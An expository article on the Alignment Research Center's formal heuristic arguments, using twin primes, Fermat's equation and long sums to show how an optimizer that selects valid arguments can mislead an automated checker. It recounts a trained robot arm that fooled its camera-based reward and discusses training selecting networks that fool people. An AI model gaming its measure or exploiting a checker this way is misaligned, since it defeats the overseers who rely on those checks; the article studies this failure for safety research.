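# How uncertain arguments fail when an optimizer selects the convincing ones

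## What a heuristic argument is and why its source matters

A heuristic argument is a formal argument that supports a best estimate of a quantity without proving it. Mathematicians and scientists have long used informal versions. To guess how often the digit 0 appears in π, they treat the digits as random and answer one time in ten. To predict how fast a gas spreads through a room, they treat the movements of its molecules as unrelated. Such estimates are often good and much easier to get than proofs. But heuristic arguments are defeasible, meaning that a further consideration can overturn them even when no step was mistaken.

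The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, hopes to write such arguments in a formal language that a computer can evaluate, and to use them to reason about large neural networks. A computer search, not a person, would produce these arguments. But if the search keeps whichever arguments lead to a desired estimate, it can end up with misleading ones, even though every step in them is valid.

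### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), the paper that launched ARC's programme, begins with twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs, and as of September 2026 nobody had proved it. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), the closest result came from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 186 apart.

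An estimate of the number of twin primes takes a few lines. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N equal to one million, that is about one chance in 14. The number x + 2 has practically the same chance. The unknown part is how the two events relate: does the primality of x make that of x + 2 more likely, or less? Without any information on the point, the natural default is to treat the events as independent and multiply:

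P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/(ln N)²

There should then be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows, and if we also treat the pairs as independent of one another, the probability that infinitely many exist is 1. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence. In its general form, it means estimating the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y until someone points out a relation between X and Y. The rest of the argument is ordinary deduction.

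The same reasoning fails completely for neighbouring numbers. Each of x and x + 1 is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the presumption of independence again predicts N/(ln N)² pairs, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two neighbours is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Parity also matters for twin primes, but there it raises the estimate. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. In fact both are odd half the time, so the estimate should be multiplied by 2, whereas for neighbouring numbers the parity factor is zero. Similarly, independence would give a 4/9 chance that 3 divides neither number, but the true chance is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The estimate is therefore multiplied by 3/4. The corresponding factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and the product over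 all primes converges to about 1.32.

These corrections improve the estimate. Below one million, the plain formula gives about 5,200 twin prime pairs, and the factor of 1.32 raises this to about 6,900. The plain formula also fixes the chance of being prime at 1/ln N, and letting that chance fall gradually as x increases raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true count is 8,169. But until someone proves the conjecture, nobody can rule out a further fact that limits twin primes to a finite number, as parity limits neighbouring primes to the single pair 2 and 3.

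The method also applies outside number theory. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and we can ask whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. If we treat the output bits as independent fair coin tosses, each input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A program of this kind is closer to a neural network than the primes are, because its definition is fully known but its overall behaviour is very hard to derive.

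### Chance and defeasibility

Two things can make an estimate of this kind wrong, and the first is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the rough formula gives each x about one chance in a hundred of starting a twin prime pair, so the expected number of pairs in the interval is about one. Finding none, or several, would not be surprising. The interval actually contains four pairs, the first being 10,007 and 10,009. The estimate allows for this kind of error, since an expected count of one implies a probability of about 37% that the interval is empty.

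The other source of uncertainty is defeasibility, which the estimate doesn't account for. The argument about neighbouring numbers assigned probability 1 to a false conclusion. As Christiano and colleagues stress, the probabilities in a heuristic argument quantify only the uncertainty from chance. A probability of 1 means that the conclusion is certain if no relevant relation has been overlooked, and the argument includes no estimate of how likely it is that one has been.

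Philosophers and lawyers studied defeasible reasoning long before ARC did. *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (van Eemeren et al., 2014) traces the idea to a 1948 lecture by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that a claim in court can fail even when all the conditions that normally suffice for it are met, because a recognized exception applies. A consideration that overturns or weakens a defeasible argument is called a defeater, and the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a vase looks red, which is a reason to believe it is red. An invoice that lists the vase as white is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to believe the opposite. A red lamp found shining on the vase is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the inference from looking red to being red without giving any reason to think the vase is another colour.

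Parity works in both ways against the argument about neighbouring numbers. It removes the reason for multiplying the two probabilities, and it also gives the correct count. Many defeaters only remove the reason for a conclusion. Someone who learns about the red lamp can suspend judgement about the vase, but the programs ARC has in mind must always return a number.

### Proof verifiers and heuristic estimators

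A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues propose a counterpart for heuristic arguments called a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best estimate of the quantity.

| | Proof verifier | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A formal statement | A formal expression for a quantity |
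| Support | One purported proof | Any number of heuristic arguments |
| Output | Proved, disproved or undecided | A number |
| Output without any support | Undecided | A default estimate |
| Effect of further arguments | None once a proof is in | The estimate can move again |

Neither program searches for arguments of its own. Both depend entirely on what someone else supplies.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates the intended behaviour with a sum of twenty digits. Each is the sixth digit after the decimal point of the square root of a whole number from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the sensible guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the total is 90. Each argument is a computation of one digit. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which moves the estimate to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which moves it back to 90. Once the estimator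 has all twenty computations, it returns the exact total.

A cruder estimator works on logic circuits, which combine random bits through gates such as AND and OR. It assigns each input a probability of ½ of being 1, then goes through the circuit gate by gate, treating the two inputs to every gate as independent. At an AND gate, it multiplies the two probabilities. On a small three-input circuit in the 2022 paper, this method gives a 47% chance that the output is 1, but the true figure is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. A better estimator would accept an argument about the shared input and revise its estimate.

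What "better" should mean is largely an open question. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a reasonable estimator ought to have:

- Linearity: the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates, and the estimate for a known constant is that constant.
- Respect for proofs: if someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate is never negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
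- Indifference to repetition and order: stating an argument twice, or stating the arguments in a different order, changes nothing.
- Indifference to irrelevance: an argument that has no bearing on the quantity leaves the estimate where it was.
- The presumption of independence: if no argument gives a reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate for their product is the product of their estimates.

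They knew of no estimator that had all of these. Their best candidate sometimes gave a negative estimate for the average of a squared number, even though an elementary proof shows that this average can't be negative. ARC's later work added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors, but left open how to formalize it. The estimator that the research programme needs is therefore still hypothetical. Many of the difficulties with selection, however, arise for any checker, meaning any program, model or person that scores an argument.

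### Why anyone wants arguments that no person reads

Developers learn what a neural network does mainly by running it on many examples. A large random sample is strong evidence about typical behaviour, and an overlooked relation cannot overturn it the way parity overturned the estimate for neighbouring numbers. But a sample reveals little about failures too rare to appear in testing, or about inputs unlike those sampled. Developers have to reason from the network's internal structure to learn about these.

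Christiano and colleagues compare three ways of explaining a neural network's behavior. Interpretability researchers look for explanations that people can understand, and their conclusions are uncertain and open to revision. Formal proofs give final conclusions that a machine can check. Formal heuristic arguments could also be checked by a machine, but their conclusions would be uncertain and open to revision. People would not need to understand these arguments, which matters because a network's workings may have no compact description in human terms.

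Dropping the requirement of certainty matters because a proof about a network has to account for every interaction among its parts, including incidental ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image classifier in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. To guarantee the later neuron's behaviour, a proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. In a heuristic argument, one assumes there is no such neuron until someone points one out.

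Some evidence suggests that this relaxation makes estimates more accurate. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small network, and found that shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. A heuristic estimate for the same network, which approximated error terms where the proofs had to use worst-case values, came much closer to the true accuracy. However, the network was very small and performed an algorithmic task, and the estimate lacked the guarantee that the bounds had.

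### Valid arguments that mislead

A proof's worth does not depend on who supplies it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it a day after its publication. No person had read all of it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Alpöge had dreamed of this result since college, and his employer had just gone public, but neither fact affects whether the theorem is true. In a sound proof system, a false statement has no valid proof, however motivated the prover or long the search.

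Heuristic arguments offer no such protection. The twenty digits in ARC's example add up to 78, but the first correct computation moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues accept that this will happen with any estimator, however good, so they leave out of their list "monotonic improvement", the property that every further argument brings the estimate closer to the true value.

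If the arguments arrive in no particular order, such setbacks are a matter of luck, and further arguments tend to repair them. But someone who wanted a high total could submit only the four computations that yield an 8 or a 9, raising the estimate to 106. Each of the four is correct, but the estimate is misleading because it uses the default of 4.5 for each of the other sixteen digits. That default is a fair guess when nobody has examined the digits, but these were withheld by someone who had, and they average 2.75.

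In Pollock's terms, the news that someone selected the arguments is an undercutting defeater. It weakens the inference from the four computations to the total without contradicting any of them. A person who heard it would become suspicious, but a heuristic estimator as ARC defines it cannot make that adjustment, because its input consists of the arguments alone, with no record of how they were chosen. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a robust estimate from untrusted arguments would also require beliefs about the process that produced them.

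### Goodhart's law and two kinds of search

Goodhart's law describes the wider pattern, in which a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's research, recalls an experiment at OpenAI that fits the law well. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success by a camera image. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The image is a reasonable guide to whether an arm is holding the ball when the arm moves without regard to the camera. But training favoured any behaviour that produced the right image, including blocking the camera's view.

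With heuristic arguments, the measure is the checker's estimate of a quantity and the goal is the quantity's true value. The optimizer can be any process that searches for what scores highest. It could be gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of numerical settings used to train neural networks), a program that generates a thousand arguments and keeps the most convincing, or a capable model that is trying to persuade.

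It matters what the optimizer can vary. In a search over arguments, the object stays fixed, and the search affects only which considerations reach the estimator. The twenty digits add up to 78 whatever anyone submits. ARC's proposal to fit an explanation to a network by gradient descent involves this kind of search. If the result is misleading, the remedy is to find the considerations the search left out.

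A search over objects changes the thing being evaluated. Suppose an engineer needs a circuit that rarely outputs 1, and uses a program to try designs and keep the one with the lowest gate-by-gate estimate. The program might return a circuit that joins ten copies of a single input through AND gates. The gate-by-gate method treats the copies as ten independent bits and estimates the chance of a 1 as 1 in 1,024, but the true chance is one half. The search selected a design for which the default assumption is badly wrong, so the estimate failed even though nobody withheld an argument about the circuit. The search would have passed over designs that the method correctly estimated at 1 in 100. Christiano and colleagues mention a use of heuristic estimates that would involve this type of search, which is training a network to lower its estimated risk of catastrophic failure.

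The two searches can also run at the same time. ARC expects to have to fit its explanations alongside the training of the network they describe, so the network would change during the search for arguments about it.

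## Fermat's equation: an honest estimate overturned by an overlooked fact

Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Christiano and colleagues use the equation to show how further considerations change a heuristic estimate.

### Where the estimate presumes independence

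For fixed n and a, and any whole number b from 1 to a, aⁿ + bⁿ is greater than aⁿ and at most 2aⁿ. This range contains aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b, and about ka are perfect nth powers, where k = 2^(1/n) − 1. For n = 4, k is about 0.19, so the number of fourth powers in the range is 1 when a is 6 and 18 when a is 100.

A solution is a number that has both properties. Nobody can easily calculate how often that happens, so the argument presumes independence three times:

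1. For a number picked at random from the range, it treats the two properties as independent and multiplies their probabilities, a/aⁿ and ka/aⁿ.
2. It treats the aⁿ numbers in the range as independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them has both properties is then about k/aⁿ⁻².
3. It treats different values of a as independent, and combines these chances over all a.

The result depends on how quickly k/aⁿ⁻² shrinks as a grows. For n = 2 it does not shrink. For n = 3 it shrinks like 1/a, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though very slowly. For n = 4 it shrinks like 1/a², and the sum is finite. The estimated probability that a solution exists is therefore 100% for n = 2 and n = 3, 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all higher exponents together.

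Erdos and Ulam (1971) proved this pattern for random sequences in *Some Probabilistic Remarks on Fermat's Last Theorem*. They replaced the nth powers with a random sequence of whole numbers that thins out at the same rate. With probability 1, only finitely many pairs of terms add up to another term if the exponent is above 3, and infinitely many pairs do if it is 3 or less. The heuristic step is to assume that the actual powers behave like a typical random sequence.

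### Four corrections for fourth powers

The figure of 2.8% is a first guess, and Christiano and colleagues revise it four times.

They first check a = 6, where the estimate included about a 0.5% chance of a solution. The only fourth power between 6⁴ and twice 6⁴ is 7⁴, or 2,401. Subtracting 6⁴ leaves 1,105, which is not a fourth power, so there is no solution, and the overall estimate falls to 2.3%. This result need not be a sign of any deeper structure, since the estimate already gave a 99.5% chance of finding no solution there.

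Next, they allow for multiples. If a, b and c satisfy the equation, so do 2a, 2b and 2c. A solution whose terms share a factor is therefore a multiple of a smaller one and does not make it more likely that a solution exists. Only pairs a and b without a common factor count, and they make up 6/π², or about 61%, of all pairs. This lowers the estimate to 1.4%.

The third correction accounts for uneven spacing. Half the sums a⁴ + b⁴ have b below a/2, and these all lie in the lowest sixteenth of the range. Fourth powers are also somewhat denser near the bottom, so the sums and fourth powers coincide more often than if each were spread evenly. This raises the estimate by about 18%, to 1.7%.

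Finally, they consider remainders on division by 5. A fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 if 5 divides the number being raised, and 1 otherwise. If 5 divides neither a nor b, then a⁴ + b⁴ leaves a remainder of 2 and cannot be a fourth power. If 5 divides just one of them, the sum leaves a remainder of 1, as most fourth powers do. The first case lowers the estimate and the second raises it by more, for a net rise of a third, to 2.2%.

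Each correction replaces a default assumption with a fact about fourth powers, but none changes the conclusion that a solution is unlikely. Checking more small cases strengthens that conclusion, because most of the remaining probability of a solution is at small values of a. After a modest number of checks, Christiano and colleagues put the chance that there is no solution at 99.99%. Fermat had already proved that there is no solution for fourth powers.

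### The identity that defeats the estimate for cubes

For cubes, the estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, but they are sparse, with about one for a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. If the estimate were sound, such a search would still find none about 5% of the time, so the result casts doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it.

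The corrections that worked for fourth powers don't help here. Removing multiples cuts the expected number of solutions to 61% of its former value, but 61% of an infinite sum is still infinite. Even many sound corrections of this size would leave the estimate at 100%.

The fact that overturns it is an algebraic identity that turns one solution into another. The version Christiano and colleagues use contains ninth powers, but there is a simpler one, which Reznick and Rouse (2010), in *On the sums of two cubes*, trace to a book that François Viète published in 1591. Suppose that a³ + b³ = c³, with a larger than b. Then Viète's formula, rearranged, gives a second solution:

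[b(2a³ + b³)]³ + [c(a³ − b³)]³ = [a(a³ + 2b³)]³

To check it, let u = a³ and v = b³, so that c³ = u + v. Moving the first term to the right-hand side leaves (u + v)(u − v)³ on the left and u(u + 2v)³ − v(2u + v)³ on the right. Both expand to u⁴ − 2u³v + 2uv³ − v⁴.

The new numbers are roughly the fourth powers of the old ones, so a solution in three-digit numbers would lead to one in numbers of about twelve digits, then to one of about fifty digits, and so on. A single solution would therefore guarantee infinitely many more that are not multiples of the first, so the third presumption of independence, between different values of a, fails badly.

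That alone doesn't show that there are no solutions. According to Christiano and colleagues, a much more careful analysis shows the converse, that every large solution arises from a smaller one through their version of the identity. Any solution could then be traced back to a small one, and a search of the small numbers finds none, so the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

The related equation x³ + y³ = 189z³ has the solution 4³ + 5³ = 189. Applying Viète's identity to 4 and 5 gives another, 1,265³ − 1,256³ = 189 × 61³, and Reznick and Rouse note that repeating the procedure yields infinitely many solutions. Fermat's equation has no first solution from which to start such a chain. The simple heuristic predicts that solutions to both equations will appear at the same slow rate, because it doesn't account for the chains. Erdos and Ulam had noted that the cubes are an exception to their theorem, since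 a random sequence of the same density would have no chance of behaving as the cubes do.

### Euler's conjecture, where the estimate was right

In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The same kind of estimate applies to this equation. If a is the largest of a, b and c, there are about a² ways to choose the other two. Neighbouring fourth powers near a⁴ are about 4a³ apart, so the chance that a given sum is a fourth power is on the order of 1/a³. The expected number of solutions for each a therefore shrinks like 1/a, as it did for cubes, and the heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, thinly spread.

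When Erdos and Ulam wrote in 1971, the question was still open. Noam Elkies refuted the conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

For fourth powers, a search of every d up to 400,000 would have found nothing, just as the search for cubes found nothing up to a million. Neither the estimate nor the search could show that the first result was due to chance and the second to an overlooked structure. *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two problems and concludes that Euler's conjecture should fail on probabilistic grounds, which leaves the case of cubes as the only surprise.

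Christiano and colleagues regard the cubes as unusual, and write that a naive prediction of very few solutions is typically correct. But other such estimates have also failed. Pomerance (2016), in *Why the ABC conjecture*, considers sums of two powers that equal a third power, where the exponents may differ but are all at least 4. The heuristic suggests finitely many solutions, yet 17⁴ + 34⁴ = 17⁵ belongs to an infinite family. Requiring the terms to have no common factor excludes that family. For a related conjecture about four numbers that add up to zero, the same requirement is not enough, because a polynomial identity gives infinitely many exceptions whose terms have no common factor. School algebra is enough to check the identity, but nothing in the original estimate suggests that it exists.

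### Choosing among sound corrections

Christiano and colleagues applied their four corrections for fourth powers whichever way they pointed. Suppose instead that someone wanted a particular answer and presented only the corrections that favoured it. The last two columns below are a rough calculation that does not appear in their paper:

| Correction | Multiplies the estimate by | All four | Only those that raise it | Only those that lower it |
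|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Small case, a = 6 | 0.83 | 2.3% | omitted | 2.3% |
| Multiples of smaller solutions | 0.61 | 1.4% | omitted | 1.4% |
| Uneven spacing | 1.18 | 1.7% | 3.3% | omitted |
| Remainders on division by 5 | 1.33 | 2.2% | 4.4% | omitted |

The two selections give estimates of about 4.4% and 1.4%, which differ by a factor of three, although every correction in both is sound.

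The gap widens if the search for corrections continues. Christiano and colleagues mention that other divisors produce similar adjustments, some upward and some downward. On division by 13, fourth powers leave a remainder of 0, 1, 3 or 9, and no two of the non-zero remainders add up to another, so in any solution a or b must be a multiple of 13. This multiplies the estimate by about 0.57. On division by 16, even fourth powers leave 0 and odd ones leave 1, so the sum of an odd and an even one always leaves the right remainder. This multiplies the estimate by about 5.3. Adding the correction for 13 to the lowering list reduces that list's estimate to 0.8%, and adding the correction for 16 to the raising list increases that list's estimate to above 20%. Even the balanced figure of 2.2% depends on where the list of divisors stopped.

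Fourth powers avoid this problem because checking small cases shrinks every version of the estimate. A computer can quickly rule out every a up to 10,000, and even the most inflated list then gives only about a 0.02% chance of a solution. Someone arguing for a high figure would have to leave out that check. For cubes, the estimate stays at 100% after a search to any fixed limit, so someone who wanted that answer would only have to leave out the identity.

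### Two gates with a shared input

An overlooked relation also explains why the gate-by-gate method gave 47% instead of 25% for the small logic circuit in the 2022 paper. The circuit has three random input bits and ends by comparing two AND gates, with an output of 1 when they differ. The following wiring reproduces the paper's numbers:

- A shared gate is 1 when the first and third inputs differ. Its probability is 1/2.
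- The left AND gate combines the shared gate with "the first or second input is 1", which has probability 3/4. The product is 3/8.
- The right AND gate combines the shared gate with "the second or third input is 1", which also gives 3/8.

If the AND gates were independent, they would differ with probability (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64. The figures of 3/8 are correct, because each gate is 1 on three of the eight possible inputs. The mistake is combining them as if the gates were independent. Both AND gates are 0 whenever the gate they share is 0, and both are 1 on two of the eight inputs, compared with about one if they were independent. They therefore differ on only two inputs, so the true probability is 2/8.

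A reader can find the shared gate in a diagram, or can run all eight inputs instead of estimating. Neither is practical for a large neural network. In a standard layered network, every unit in a layer typically receives signals from the same units in the previous layer, so nearly all of them share causes. A layer of 1,000 units contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and a relation within any of them might affect the output. Testing can also miss such a relation. Suppose two safeguards each fail on one input in 100,000. If they are independent, they fail together on one input in ten billion, but if they share a cause, they could fail together on one in 100,000. A test on 10,000 inputs would probably show no failures in either case.

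Researchers can keep track of such relations when the network's weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple layered networks. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and carries summary statistics of the units' activity forward, layer by layer. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it gives more accurate estimates than running the network on random samples when the layers are wide. But the theorem behind it requires the estimate to be good only on average over random weights, as the width grows.

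Even in random networks, the independence of outputs can depend on the activation function, the rule that converts a unit's input into its output. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) found that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if this function averages to zero. The widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, does not meet this condition unless it is shifted.

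Training makes the problem harder because it adjusts the weights together, which creates relations that the random case doesn't have. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls the search for sufficiently specific explanations of a trained model the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan, since there is no simple reason to expect the search to be feasible. The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of the programme, adds that the relations behind a hidden, dangerous behaviour may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training. An explanation would have to include them while leaving out countless other relations that also contribute nothing.

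## A sum estimated from hand-picked terms

We can't easily say in general how far a selection of sound corrections can move an estimate like the one for fourth powers, because each correction depends on different number theory. Sums are easier to analyse because, if every argument computes one term, we can calculate how much error a selection introduces and how much further work is needed to correct it.

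### Three terms

Christiano and colleagues start with the sum A + B + C, where each term is either +1 or −1. If there is no reason to favour either sign, the default estimate is 0 for each term and for the sum. If someone then proves that A = 1, the estimate of the sum rises to 1, as it should. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is actually −1, so a correct proof has moved the estimate from one unit away from the truth to two.

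When nobody selected the proof, this is just bad luck. Given that A = 1, there is a one in four chance that B and C are both −1, and in every other case the proof brings the estimate closer to the truth. But someone who knows all three values can mislead with a single true proof three times out of four. The signs disagree in six of the eight possible cases, and whenever they do, one term has the opposite sign to the total. Proving the value of that term alone makes the estimate worse.

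### What one computed term adds

The same rule applies to much longer sums. One of the paper's examples is the total weight of all round trips that visit every point in a set once, where a trip's weight is the product of the numbers on its links. With 20 points there are about 10¹⁷ trips, far too many to add up, but an argument can consist of a single trip and its weight. If that weight is three units higher than the estimator's default for the trip, the estimate for the total rises by three.

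The estimate rises by no more than that. This may seem odd, because someone who drew 1,000 terms at random and found that each was 7 would conclude that the rest were probably about 7 too, and would revise the estimate by far more. Christiano and colleagues call this an inductive update. They are mainly interested in estimators that make only deductive updates, in which a computed term changes the estimate by its own amount, partly because a sample can show that a quantity is large without showing why.

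An inductive update is justified only if the examples are representative, so it depends on how they were chosen. A deductive update does not, because each term adds its value to the sum however it was chosen. A deductive estimator is therefore harder to mislead with a few hand-picked terms, but many such terms can still make its estimate badly wrong.

### Ten thousand terms

If a sum has 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01 with no apparent pattern, most of the pluses and minuses cancel. The total has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the default estimate of 0 is typically off by about 1.

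About 5,000 of the terms are positive. Someone who computes all of these and submits nothing else raises the estimate to 5,000 × 0.01, or +50. Every computation is correct, yet the estimate is now about fifty times further from the truth than it was without any arguments. The table compares this selection with terms picked at random:

| Terms computed | Typical error if picked at random | Estimate if the positive terms come first |
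|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | about +10 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | about +50 |
| 7,500 | 0.50 | about +25 |
| 9,900 | 0.10 | about +1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | the exact total |

An error margin would make matters worse. If the estimator treated the 5,000 uncomputed terms as unselected, it would give their total a standard deviation of 0.71 and report 50 ± 0.7, so the margin would have shrunk even though the real error had grown.

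The error grows with the number of terms, because selected terms don't cancel the way unselected ones do. Suppose there are N terms, each of size a, and half are positive. Unselected terms mostly cancel, so their total is typically about a√N, which is one standard deviation. The positive terms alone add up to aN/2, so selecting them can move the estimate √N/2 standard deviations away from the truth. That is 5 standard deviations for 100 terms, 50 for 10,000 and 500 for a million. Christiano and colleagues give the possible error for sums of this kind as roughly √N standard deviations, which grows at the same rate.

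Computing more terms corrects the estimate slowly. Once all the positive terms are in, each remaining term lowers the estimate by 0.01, so it takes 4,900 of them to bring it from +50 back to +1. Computing k terms at random before the selection begins doesn't help much either. About half of the remaining 10,000 − k terms are positive, and someone who selects those can still raise the estimate by about 0.005 × (10,000 − k). Keeping that increase below 1 would require computing about 9,800 terms at random first, and it would then be easier to compute the last 200 and get the exact sum.

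### Infinitely many terms

An infinite sum has no last term, so nobody can finish it. Christiano and colleagues consider

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern, and s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1. The terms shrink as x increases, but slowly.

If we treat the signs as independent, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the squared terms, 1 + 1/2²ˢ + 1/3²ˢ + …. This is finite because 2s is greater than 1, so X is finite with probability 1. The positive terms alone, however, add up to infinity. On average they contribute half of 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which grows without limit because s is less than 1. The negative terms likewise add up to minus infinity. So whatever terms an estimator has already received, someone can raise its estimate as high as they like by computing more positive terms, or lower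 it as far as they like by computing more negative ones.

For s = 2/3, the variance is about 3.6, so X is typically within about two units of zero. Computing the positive terms among roughly the first 300,000 raises the estimate to +100. Computing the negative terms among the first 2.4 million then lowers it to −100, and computing the remaining positive terms among the first 8.1 million raises it back to +100. Each swing requires more terms than the last, but always a finite number.

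The example depends on the range of s. If s is 1/2 or less, the variance is infinite and the total does not converge to a finite value. If s is greater than 1, the sum is absolutely convergent, meaning the terms have a finite sum even when we ignore their signs, so selecting terms can cause only a limited error. For s = 2, that sum is about 1.64, and once the estimate includes the first 100 terms, the rest can change it by at most 0.01. If s is greater than 1/2 but at most 1, the sum converges only because terms of opposite sign cancel, and showing only terms of one sign removes that cancellation.

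### Why a provable bound does not help

X has no provable upper or lower limit, but such limits would not force the estimate to settle. To show this, Christiano and colleagues take the sum with s = 2/3 and clip it, replacing any total above 1 with 1 and any total below −1 with −1. Their definition clips the running totals and takes the highest level to which these keep returning, so the clipped quantity is defined even if the running totals never settle. It provably lies between −1 and 1.

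Suppose someone computes negative terms that add up to less than −100. The clipped total can then be above −1 only if the remaining terms add up to more than 99. The sum of those terms has a standard deviation of at most 1.9, so the estimator gives this a probability below 1%, and its estimate is close to −1. Computing enough positive terms will then bring the visible total above +100 and the estimate close to +1. Since the positive and negative terms never run out, the estimate can swing back and forth forever, whatever the true value is.

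The bound keeps the estimate between −1 and 1, but this helps little if the quantity is a probability, which lies between 0 and 1 by definition. An uninformative estimate that swings from nearly 0 to nearly 1 still stays within the bound.

The computed terms can even conflict with a provable bound. For example, five quantities, y₁ to y₅, might each have a variance of 1, and each neighbouring pair might have a covariance of 0.9 (covariance measures how much two quantities vary together). In the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅, the five variances contribute 5 and the four neighbouring pairs contribute −7.2. If the estimator counts the covariances of all other pairs as zero, it gets −2.2, but a variance can never be negative.

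Raising the answer to 0 would satisfy the bound, but only by assuming that the uncomputed terms exactly cancel the computed ones. Christiano and colleagues prefer to infer the missing covariances from the known ones: 0.81 for quantities two places apart, about 0.73 for three places, and so on. This gives a variance of about 1. They can do this efficiently for some patterns of missing terms, but they don't know whether the method generalizes.

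### Terms chosen at random

An estimate from a small share of the terms can avoid this failure if nobody selects the terms for their values. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example about prime factors. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 12 scores −1 because it has three prime factors, 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate S, the average score of all whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

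Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Ordinary sampling divides this total by 1,000 and gives an estimate of 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's method divides it by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000004, because it leaves the score of each unchecked number at its default of 0.

In this case the default is far more accurate. If the scores behave like independent coin tosses, S is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, whereas an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03.

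ARC's rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour looks like examined behaviour, but it allows choosing at random what to examine. The scores of 65,536 randomly chosen numbers nearly cancel, and typically move the estimate by about 0.0000002. The same number of hand-picked numbers that all score +1 would move it by 0.00006, twice the typical size of S. Showing every number that scores +1, and no others, would take it to about 0.5. The formula doesn't adjust for a suspicious run of +1s.

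The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids extrapolating from a network's behaviour because training selects heavily for weights that look good to people, and possibly for weights that fool them. Good behaviour on the inputs people have examined may therefore not carry over to the rest. ARC is willing to use samples to learn about the data a network receives, such as how often users ask for help with homework, because nobody has optimized that data to look good or to fool people.

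The method's accuracy depends on the assumptions that the scores average out to zero and that the scores of different numbers are unrelated. Mathematicians proved the first long ago. The Alignment Research Center describes the second as unproved but says that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude have since proved. The theorem implies that the surplus of one score over the other among the first N numbers grows hardly faster than √N, which is roughly what would happen if the scores were independent, like coin tosses.

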